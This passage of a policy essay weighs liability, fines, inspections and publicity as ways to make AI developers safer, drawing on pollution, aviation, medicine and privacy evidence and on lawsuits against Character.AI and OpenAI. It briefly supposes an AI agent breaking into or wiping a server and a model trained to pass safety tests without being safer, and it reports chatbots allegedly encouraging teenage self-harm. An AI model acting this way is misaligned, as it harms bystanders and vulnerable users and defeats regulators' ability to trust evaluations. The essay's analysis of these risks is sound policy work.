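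The idea resembles an existing rule that lets juries infer negligence from accidents that don't normally happen when people are careful. Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One would cover conduct that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. The other would cover a breach of clear safety expectations held by the user or someone else. An agent breaking into a server to collect prices would probably count as a malfunction under both.

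The malfunction doctrine could make a lawsuit affordable for the server's owner. Finding an expert to testify that a developer's testing was inadequate could be difficult and expensive. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand their models, and outside experts often have friends or shares in these companies, or depend on them for access. If the doctrine raised the share of victims who could prove their case from 20% to 30%, that share would exceed the 25% at which basic testing saves the rich developer in the example money under negligence.

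The doctrine would leave developers with a defence, so they would still gain from being careful. This is its main advantage over strict liability for the largest harms. That advantage would shrink as courts applied the doctrine more aggressively, because a developer that expected to lose every case would be in the same position as one facing strict liability.

It also wouldn't help every victim. Negligence law gives only limited protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so someone defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim, even if the agent had obviously malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the developer's duty of care to cover such cases, by borrowing from the law on fraud, hacking and other wrongs. And a model that helps a criminal by doing what it was designed to do, such as sending emails efficiently, hasn't malfunctioned. The victim would then still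 have to prove that the developer was careless to release it without better safeguards.

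## Did liability make other industries safer?

There have been too few lawsuits against AI developers to show whether liability makes them more careful. Economists know more about other industries, mainly from cases where the law changed for some companies but not others. The results differ a lot between industries. Chemical companies seem to do less to prevent pollution when the law protects them from paying for it, but pilots of small aircraft had fewer accidents after they lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Most studies of doctors find that liability has little effect.

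### Pollution

Under a 1980 US law known as Superfund, companies have to pay for cleaning up the toxic sites they leave behind, however careful they were. Cleaning up a high-priority site costs about $43 million on average, which can bankrupt a company that runs a single plant. The government may then try to collect from its parent company. Before 1998, courts in much of the country made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some places if it merely could have. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent would normally owe something only if it had operated the polluting plant itself or abused the corporate form.

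Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling as a natural experiment. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with changes at plants in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view. Over the next five years, the affected plants increased their toxic releases into the ground by an estimated 5–9% relative to the others. They also cut back by 15–17% on changes to their production processes that would have reduced pollution.

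Several details fit the theory that a company takes less care when it has less to lose. Output barely changed, so the extra pollution didn't come from making more goods. Plants without a parent company had no reason to respond to the ruling, and they didn't pollute more. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and a parent's liability matters most when its subsidiary can't pay.

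But the pollution estimate depends heavily on how Akey and Appel handled zeros. Most plants report no ground pollution for a given chemical, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, showed that this common fix can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. They reran Akey and Appel's simplest comparison on the same data using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros. The 5% increase became a decrease of about 5%, with a margin of error from about a 27% decrease to about a 25% increase.

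So it is unclear whether pollution rose. The evidence that prevention fell is more convincing because it is based on whether a plant took a particular measure, a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't involve logarithms. This result is also more useful for AI, because a developer's spending on safety is easier to observe than the chance of a rare accident.

In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) compared strict liability directly with negligence. Many US states have their own versions of Superfund, and the number that held polluters strictly liable rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. The rest relied on negligence. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries from chemical spills as otherwise similar states, which at first sight made strict liability look harmful.

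The likely reason is that states with a bad record of spills were more likely to adopt strict liability. Once Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, strict liability appeared to halve the number of injuries. This result is fragile because their model predicts a state's choice partly from its past spills, which probably also predict its future spills directly. A second estimate, using only the states with strict liability, implied that injuries fell by only about 10% over five years. In the version published in 2002, they also concluded that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of spills. Strict liability plausibly reduced spills and injuries, but we don't know by how much.

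Alberini and Austin also found signs that strict liability shifts risk towards small companies. In states that had it, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no association with injuries. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. One explanation is that big companies hand dangerous work to firms with few assets to lose.

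In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

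It is less clear how common such arrangements are. Alberini and Austin cite earlier research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that many small firms entered the most hazardous industries after courts began to hold employers strictly liable for workers' long-term illnesses. In Alberini and Austin's own data, however, the number of small firms did not necessarily grow in response to strict liability. Existing small firms may instead have taken on riskier processes.

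### Why pilots had fewer accidents when they couldn't sue

Liability can also make the people it protects less careful, because someone else bears part of their loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a crash would cost an aircraft's owner $500,000, and the owner could recover $200,000 on average by suing the manufacturer. An extra inspection costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a crash by a quarter of a percentage point. With the right to sue, the inspection saves the owner $750 in expected losses, so it isn't worth buying. Without that right, it saves $1,250, so the owner buys it.

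A change in liability law usually affects both manufacturers and users, which makes its effect on each hard to measure separately. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 came close to separating them. It ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft at least 18 years old, which made up about two-thirds of the American fleet at the time. Manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and could do little to change them, so any sudden change in safety probably came from pilots and owners.

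*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) estimated that losing the right to sue reduced an aircraft's chance of an accident by about 11%. Tabarrok gave the published version's figure as 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). The effect was about the same for aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. It disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok tested a false passage date of 1987, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to something about old aircraft.

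Owners flew much less at night and retired aircraft sooner. Helland and Tabarrok also checked whether they took more precautions. They looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on the weather alone, since the pilots involved should be fairly typical. After the law, pilots in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected within the past year.

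This evidence is limited in two ways. Some of the improvement came from flying less, which is a loss to pilots as well as a gain in safety. And when Helland and Tabarrok separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had declined. Their estimate that the law would have prevented 58 deaths a year is probably too high, because it assumes that fatal accidents declined in proportion.

More importantly, the study can't show whether liability had made manufacturers design safer aircraft in the first place. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against generalising to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots know a lot about safety. People injured by a product from a company they have never heard of can't become more careful in the way pilots can.

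Liability may have harmed safety by a different route as well. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also encouraged people to build their own aircraft, which crash more often. I would be sceptical of the size of these effects, since a deep recession also hurt aircraft sales in the early 1980s. But

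 production did recover after 1994, and Cessna, which had stopped making small aircraft because of lawsuits, started again.

### Medicine

Medicine is the most studied field, and its results are the least encouraging for supporters of liability. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of being sued. Most of the studies found no significant association.

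In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty members of the US armed forces, who had no right to sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who did. The lack of a right to sue reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. So the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide more treatment, but the extra treatment doesn't seem to have made patients healthier.

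In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, however, Zabinski and Black (2022) examined five states that limited damages for pain and suffering in the early 2000s. They found that preventable safety problems in hospitals became more common there than in states without new limits. Most malpractice reforms only reduce what victims can win, so a finding that one made no difference doesn't show that abolishing liability would be harmless.

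Poor targeting is one likely reason for the weak results. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) matched hospital records from New York with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Many of the claims examined didn't involve negligence. If a careless mistake does $500,000 of harm but has a 2% chance of leading to a claim, its expected cost to the doctor is at most $10,000.

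Insurance weakens the incentive further. American doctors' premiums usually depend much more on their specialty and location than on their own record. A surgeon who takes more care may therefore save almost nothing on premiums, although a lawsuit still takes time and harms the surgeon's reputation.

### Innovation

A company can respond to liability by making its product safer or by not selling the product at all. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found evidence of both among American manufacturers. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more product research and more new products, but at very high levels they were associated with less research and fewer new products. For the average company in the sample, liability was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. The study compared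 companies and was not a natural experiment, so some of the correlation may reflect the kinds of product that attract both research and lawsuits.

Medical implants are an example of the harmful end of that range. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont won almost all of these cases, but defending them cost far more than the company had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

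*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation in implants and other medical devices before and after this surge in risk. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but patenting in polymers, the suppliers' field, did not change significantly. This is probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so they lost little by no longer supplying them, while implant makers had few other places to buy materials.

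Lawsuits against the makers of a device seem to have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) combines data on lawsuits with data on product launches by leading device companies. They found that both the companies sued and their competitors introduced fewer new products in the affected category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and the companies didn't slow their patenting. Whether patients lost out depends on how safe the missing products would have been, which launch data can't show.

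### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability probably isn't worth its cost for many widely sold products. A carmaker already has strong reasons to make safe cars because customers avoid models with a bad reputation and regulators can order a recall. They think liability adds little to these pressures and is expensive. They estimate that getting one dollar to a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Many victims also have health or life insurance that would cover part of their losses anyway.

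In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell draw too strong a conclusion from a few studies, and that a lack of proof that liability improves safety doesn't prove that it fails to. Lawsuits can uncover dangers that a company has kept from its customers and from regulators, who are often short of staff and information. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that product liability has value beyond safety and insurance, because it gives injured people a way to hold a company to account for wronging them, which neither a recall nor an insurance payment does.

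The dispute over accountability is partly about values, so better data wouldn't settle it. On safety, Polinsky and Shavell's argument is persuasive where its conditions hold, but they accept that the case for liability is stronger where market forces and regulation are weak. Both are weak for many harms from AI. If someone else's AI agent wipes a server, the server's owner can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor, because the owner was never its customer. The United States also has no comprehensive AI safety law. The argument against suing carmakers therefore gives little reason to stop bystanders from suing AI developers.

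### Which AI harms resemble the cases where liability worked?

Liability is most likely to improve safety when the responsible company can pay and controls the risk, and when victims can trace the harm to it. Superfund roughly met these conditions where a plant had a solvent parent company, because contaminated ground stays where it is and the parent could pay for better equipment. Malpractice law meets the tracing condition poorly, since so few negligent injuries lead to claims. Manufacturers of old aircraft could often pay but no longer had much control over the risk. None of these studies covers AI, so how far it meets the conditions has to be inferred.

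Chatbots made by large developers meet these conditions fairly well. These companies can afford to compensate an individual user or a bereaved family, and a record of the conversation often exists. Proving that the conversation caused a suicide is harder, because there are usually other possible causes. The developer has much more control over its product than the maker of a 20-year-old aircraft, since it can retrain the model or change its safeguards after release. Moral hazard among users is also less of a worry than in aviation, since making it harder to sue is unlikely to make a teenager in a crisis use a chatbot more cautiously.

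Autonomous agents are a mixed case. A large developer could pay for most break-ins, but the business using the agent might not be able to, and a developer could leave the riskiest uses to small companies, much as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. Tracing a break-in depends on whether anyone kept logs and whether the victim can get them. The developer trains the model, but the deployer decides which systems it can reach and how closely to supervise it. If the developer paid for all the harm, deployers would have less reason to be careful. As in aviation, this problem favours making each liable for the part of the risk it controls.

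Catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help design a pathogen, fits the conditions least well. No developer could pay for millions of deaths, and the use of an open-weight model would be hard to trace. The developer controls its safeguards but not the attacker, and it can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. The threat of liability might still lead a developer to withhold a dangerous model, as DuPont withheld its materials. That could prevent a catastrophe, but the implant makers' experience suggests that harmless users might lose access too.

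## When do fines change what companies do?

To sue a developer, a victim has to know who caused the harm. A regulator can fine a developer without any victim coming forward, so *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) favours public enforcement when victims can't easily identify who injured them. But the regulator has to discover the breach, and the fine has to be large enough to change what the developer does. The evidence on when fines work comes from pollution, workplace safety and privacy, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

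### The deterrence formula

The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. By the same reasoning, if a company saves g by breaking a rule and has a probability p of paying a fine f, the fine deters it when pf is greater than g.

Suppose a developer could save $100 million by skipping required testing and has annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised rate in November 2026, according to Fortune. If fines are capped at 3% of revenue, like the cap in the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. That deters the developer if the chance of paying the maximum is more than about 7%. A $1 million cap can't deter it, even if it is certain to pay. If the cap applies to each violation, as in California, the state would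 have to prove more than 100 violations for the fines to exceed the saving.

In practice, the chance of paying a fine would have to be higher than 7%. The EU ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, and AI revenue can grow quickly. If the developer's revenue had tripled from $16.7 billion the year before, the ceiling would be only $500 million and the chance would have to exceed 20%. Actual fines are also usually below the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of a tenth of the $1.5 billion, the chance would have to exceed 67%.

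The fine that deters one developer may differ from the fine that is best for society. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If skipping the tests causes $200 million of expected harm and the regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine should be $2 billion, which is above the EU ceiling of $1.5 billion for this developer. At the ceiling, the expected fine is $150 million. That would deter a developer that saves $100 million by skipping the tests, but not one that saves $170 million.

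In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Raising fines costs the state less than hiring more inspectors, so in Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model the best policy is the highest possible fine with a low chance of detection. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity.

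### Evidence from polluters and dangerous workplaces

*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews studies of how polluters, mostly American, respond to regulators. Inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plants regulators had targeted and at others, and they also reduced emissions. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the review, *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), plants committed fewer hazardous waste violations when the possible fines went up. Even plants already within legal limits sometimes cut their pollution further.

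*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined 217 large American pulp and paper mills and estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

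The violation rate was low to begin with, at just over 2% of mills in an average month. The mills also reported their own emissions, so fines might have led them to falsify reports instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this when they compared reports made with and without an inspector present, though they acknowledge the test is imperfect.

A fine on one frontier developer would probably get the attention of the others, because there are so few of them. But a regulator might not detect breaches as reliably as it could at the mills, which had numerical limits and had to report their emissions every month. No single number shows whether a developer has managed its model's risks adequately.

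Studies of workplace inspections provide more convincing evidence of cause and effect, because regulators chose some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian firms randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The department rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers had to select the comparison firms themselves.

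A larger study covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces in a lottery for inspections run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Inspected workplaces had about 4% fewer serious injuries over roughly four years, a result just short of statistical significance, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. This is probably an underestimate, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces not selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a 9% reduction over five years. It also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

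Neither study found that inspections harmed businesses. But the benefits of inspections may not extend to companies as large as the leading AI developers. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections leading to penalties prevented injuries at smaller workplaces but not at those with more than 250 workers. Large companies may already have specialists who deal with the problems an inspector would find.

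### Did large privacy fines change conduct?

The closest precedent for fining large technology companies is the enforcement of EU privacy rules, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making tracking cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It also ordered them to fix this within three months or pay €100,000 a day. CNIL applied France's cookie law, which relies on the GDPR's definition of consent.

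The number of reject buttons on other websites' cookie banners rose significantly after January 2022, according to *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026). Some sites acted immediately, while others waited until Google announced a new banner in April. There was no similar increase after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, or after the grace period ended in March 2021. Companies seem to have responded to a penalty for a specific design rather than to the regulator's opinion of it.

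*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes how one company that supplies consent banners to other websites added a "Reject All" button in August 2022 because of the French fines. The company added it only for users covered by the GDPR, so a change in taste alone is unlikely to explain the decision. A broader audit of 2,400 sites, *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), found that "Reject all" options became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement.

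But websites can improve their cookie banners without reducing tracking. Websites used fewer trackers after France fined Google €50 million in 2019, but tracking later rebounded, according to the business school HEC Paris. Some sites also get consent by charging users who refuse tracking. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found these paywalls on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in an earlier study. An AI developer could likewise respond to a fine for a missing safety plan by publishing a plan and changing little else.

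### Why companies comply when expected fines are low

American polluters often complied with rules even when the expected fine was less than the cost of compliance, which is when Becker's formula predicts that companies will break them. According to *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance. Economists call this unexpected compliance the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in 1988.

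In Harrington's model, a company caught breaking the rules moves into a group that faces more inspections and heavier fines, and it can leave only by complying. Getting caught therefore costs the company more than the first fine. If the developer in the earlier example faces a 5% chance of the $1.5 billion fine, the expected fine is $75 million, and skipping the tests is still cheaper. If getting caught also brought years of closer checks, costing $600 million in delayed releases, the expected cost would rise to $105 million, and the developer would do the tests.

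The EPA treats air polluters similarly. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene in 2011 after a valve that should have been open was closed. The refinery became a "high priority violator", and its fine for a minor release the next year was double the usual amount. It returned to normal scrutiny after making two investments in pollution control.

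The 2020 version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* estimated that pollution damages would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped escalating but collected the same amount in fines. Keeping damages at their current level without escalation would require fines to rise by 519%. These figures come from a model of how plants decide to invest, not from an observed change in policy. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's idea in a laboratory and found that people changed their behaviour less sharply than the theory predicts.

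Another explanation, suggested by Heyes and Rickman, is that a regulator may tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A regulator could make similar deals with AI developers, since each has several duties and will interact with the regulator repeatedly. The public would find it hard to tell such a deal from weak enforcement.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres, selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for parents who collected their children at least ten minutes late. Late pickups almost doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. There was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine.

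Gneezy and Rustichini argue that before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and a centre might even have excluded their child. From the fine, they learned that the consequences were mild. The fine was also roughly equal to what a babysitter earned in 30 to 40 minutes, so being late became a reasonably priced service.

The two economists got the same result in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). But in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2019), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people online about a similar situation and found that fines reduced how often they expected to be late. Parents' actual behavior is better evidence than survey respondents' expectations, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that small fines usually backfire.

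The result may apply less to companies, which often treat penalties as a cost already. Still, a $1 million ceiling could reassure a frontier developer's managers that a breach is affordable, much as the 10-shekel fine reassured parents. The White House task force's threat of unspecified consequences doesn't have this problem, but it gives developers little idea how to avoid them. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped parents from coming late.

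### Companies that behave well only when measured

A company can also lower its expected fine by making a breach harder to detect. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The scheme became public in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions during ordinary driving. A larger fine doesn't deter a company that is confident of passing the test, and may give it more reason to cheat.

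People can game a measurement without committing fraud. Many American air-quality monitors took readings only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. Local governments were more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests they helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

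AI developers could do something similar by training a model to do well on the required safety tests without making it safer in ordinary use. A regulator would be more likely to notice if it used tests the developer hadn't seen and compared the results with records of how the model behaves after release. It may also need legal permission for surprise checks. The inspectors of the American paper mills had to speak to a mill's managers before monitoring it, and the law didn't let them choose mills purely at random.

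### Product withdrawals, personal liability and publicity

Regulators have other ways to put pressure on a company, and each requires something different from them.

| Tool | What the company or its managers could lose | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money, often years after the breach | Proof of a breach, a high enough ceiling and a record of imposing fines |
| Withdrawal order | Sales, from the day the order takes effect | Power to act quickly, staff who can judge the risk, and clear conditions for the product's return |
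| Personal liability | Managers' own money or freedom | Evidence of who made the decision and what they knew |
| Publicity | Employees, customers and reputation | Accurate findings, permission to publish them, and an audience that can act on them |

A withdrawal order can quickly cost a company more than a fine. The developer with $50 billion in revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so withdrawing all its products for one day would cost it more in sales than it saved by skipping the tests. But users who depend on a product would lose it, so a regulator may hesitate to order the withdrawal of one that is widely used. The threat of withdrawal is more credible if the order can cover a single model or feature.

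An order to fix a problem is less drastic but can still be expensive. In the 2011 fiscal year, EPA enforcement required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, over 100 times the $168 million they paid in fines, according to The Regulatory Review. But companies may ignore an order unless they expect a penalty for disobeying it, which would explain why the formal orders had no detectable effect on the paper mills.

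Personal liability is most useful when a company can't pay a large enough fine. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use fines as far as possible before prison, because prison is a burden on everyone. The threat of prison can still deter managers who expect shareholders to pay the fine. Segerson and Tietenberg noted in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (1992) that penalties for corporate employees and officers had become more common over the previous decade.

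Employees of American paper mills could go to prison for lying about emissions. Shimshack and Ward think this gave them a strong incentive to report honestly, because they would be punished personally. In the Volkswagen case, a US court sentenced one manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison in 2017. Many teams contribute to a release at an AI developer, so it would often be difficult to identify the person responsible unless the law required a named executive to approve the release.

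Publicity can make a modest penalty much more effective. In 2009 OSHA adopted a policy of issuing a press release when its penalties for a workplace exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to compare otherwise similar cases with and without publicity. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles had 73% fewer violations after a release.

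The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), probably because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power. Leading AI researchers have a lot of bargaining power because competitors are eager to hire them. Business customers may also be able to switch to another model. A $1 million fine is too small to matter financially to a frontier developer, but it could therefore still have an effect if researchers or customers took it seriously.

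Publicity seems to work best alongside inspections and fines. Shimshack told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in written testimony (2019) that disclosure and voluntary programmes can be effective when they complement traditional enforcement, but not when they replace it. The effect of California's law therefore probably depends on whether the state checks the safety plans developers publish.

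## What have AI developers changed under legal pressure so far?

AI developers have often changed their products after a lawsuit or an official order. For example, Character.AI stopped letting minors chat freely with its chatbots, and OpenAI gave parents some control over their children's ChatGPT accounts. It is much less clear whether legal pressure caused these changes or whether they made anyone safer. The few available measurements come mostly from the developers, and they show how a model answers test questions rather than how many people are harmed.

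| Developer | Harm or complaint | Legal pressure | Main change | Measured effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Suicide of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | Lawsuit in October 2024, then more suits and a federal inquiry | No open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025 | None known |
| OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026 | OpenAI's own tests of its model's answers |
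| OpenAI | Use of personal data, no age check | Italian order in March 2023, €15 million fine in December 2024 | Privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check, April 2023 | None known |
| Cruise | Robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, October 2023 | Permit suspension in October 2023, about $2.1 million in penalties in 2024 | Driverless fleet withdrawn, software recall | None known |

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that her case set off a wave of similar lawsuits.

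On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company had presumably been working on the changes for a while, so they were probably a response to the death or to a lawsuit it expected.

Character.AI made a bigger change a year later. On 29 October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce age checks, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. By then two Texas families had also sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

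It is hard to tell how well the ban worked, because there seem to be no public figures on how many minors still got through to the chatbots. While the company was still preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a fake age. In late 2026, more than 2 million of the company's roughly 21 million US accounts still belonged to minors, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That doesn't prove the ban failed, because teenagers could keep their accounts to make videos and stories, as the Australian regulator eSafety explains.

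Even a perfect ban might not help every teenager. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that some might harm themselves when they lost access. To reduce this risk, the company phased the ban in and gave users lists of mental health resources.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The families got a quicker result than a trial would have given them, but the settlement did not show other developers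 what reasonable care requires or how much they would have to pay for failing to take it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Character.AI would therefore have been losing money even without the lawsuits, although legal costs and the loss of teenage users presumably added to its losses.

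The bankruptcy also shows how a developer can become judgment-proof. The winning bidder for the app offered $24.7 million in cash as part of a package worth over $32 million. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property, according to the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together, the two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash. The company has more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so anyone who still has a claim against it may recover only part of that claim. Google could have paid almost any award, which gave families a good reason to sue it as well.

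The sale has also created legal pressure. The News International reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' chat histories. The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety testing. The same day, OpenAI published a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and said it was planning parental controls. The controls, launched on 29 September, let parents link their account to their child's, set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, and get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026,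 OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply stricter settings to those who seemed under 18.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. This is a large improvement if the test is a good one, but OpenAI chose the conversations, defined what counted as acceptable and used automated grading. The test also did not measure the parental controls, which could be useless if teenagers open a second account.

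OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In November 2025 it told the court that he had bypassed its safeguards, in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a jury accepts that he received these warnings, the outcome may depend on whether OpenAI should have expected a distressed teenager to ignore them.

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, which had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families taking their claims to a San Francisco courtroom, where they are finding out whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible. None of these cases seems to have reached a verdict yet.

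State governments have also started to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that OpenAI faced 13 new complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

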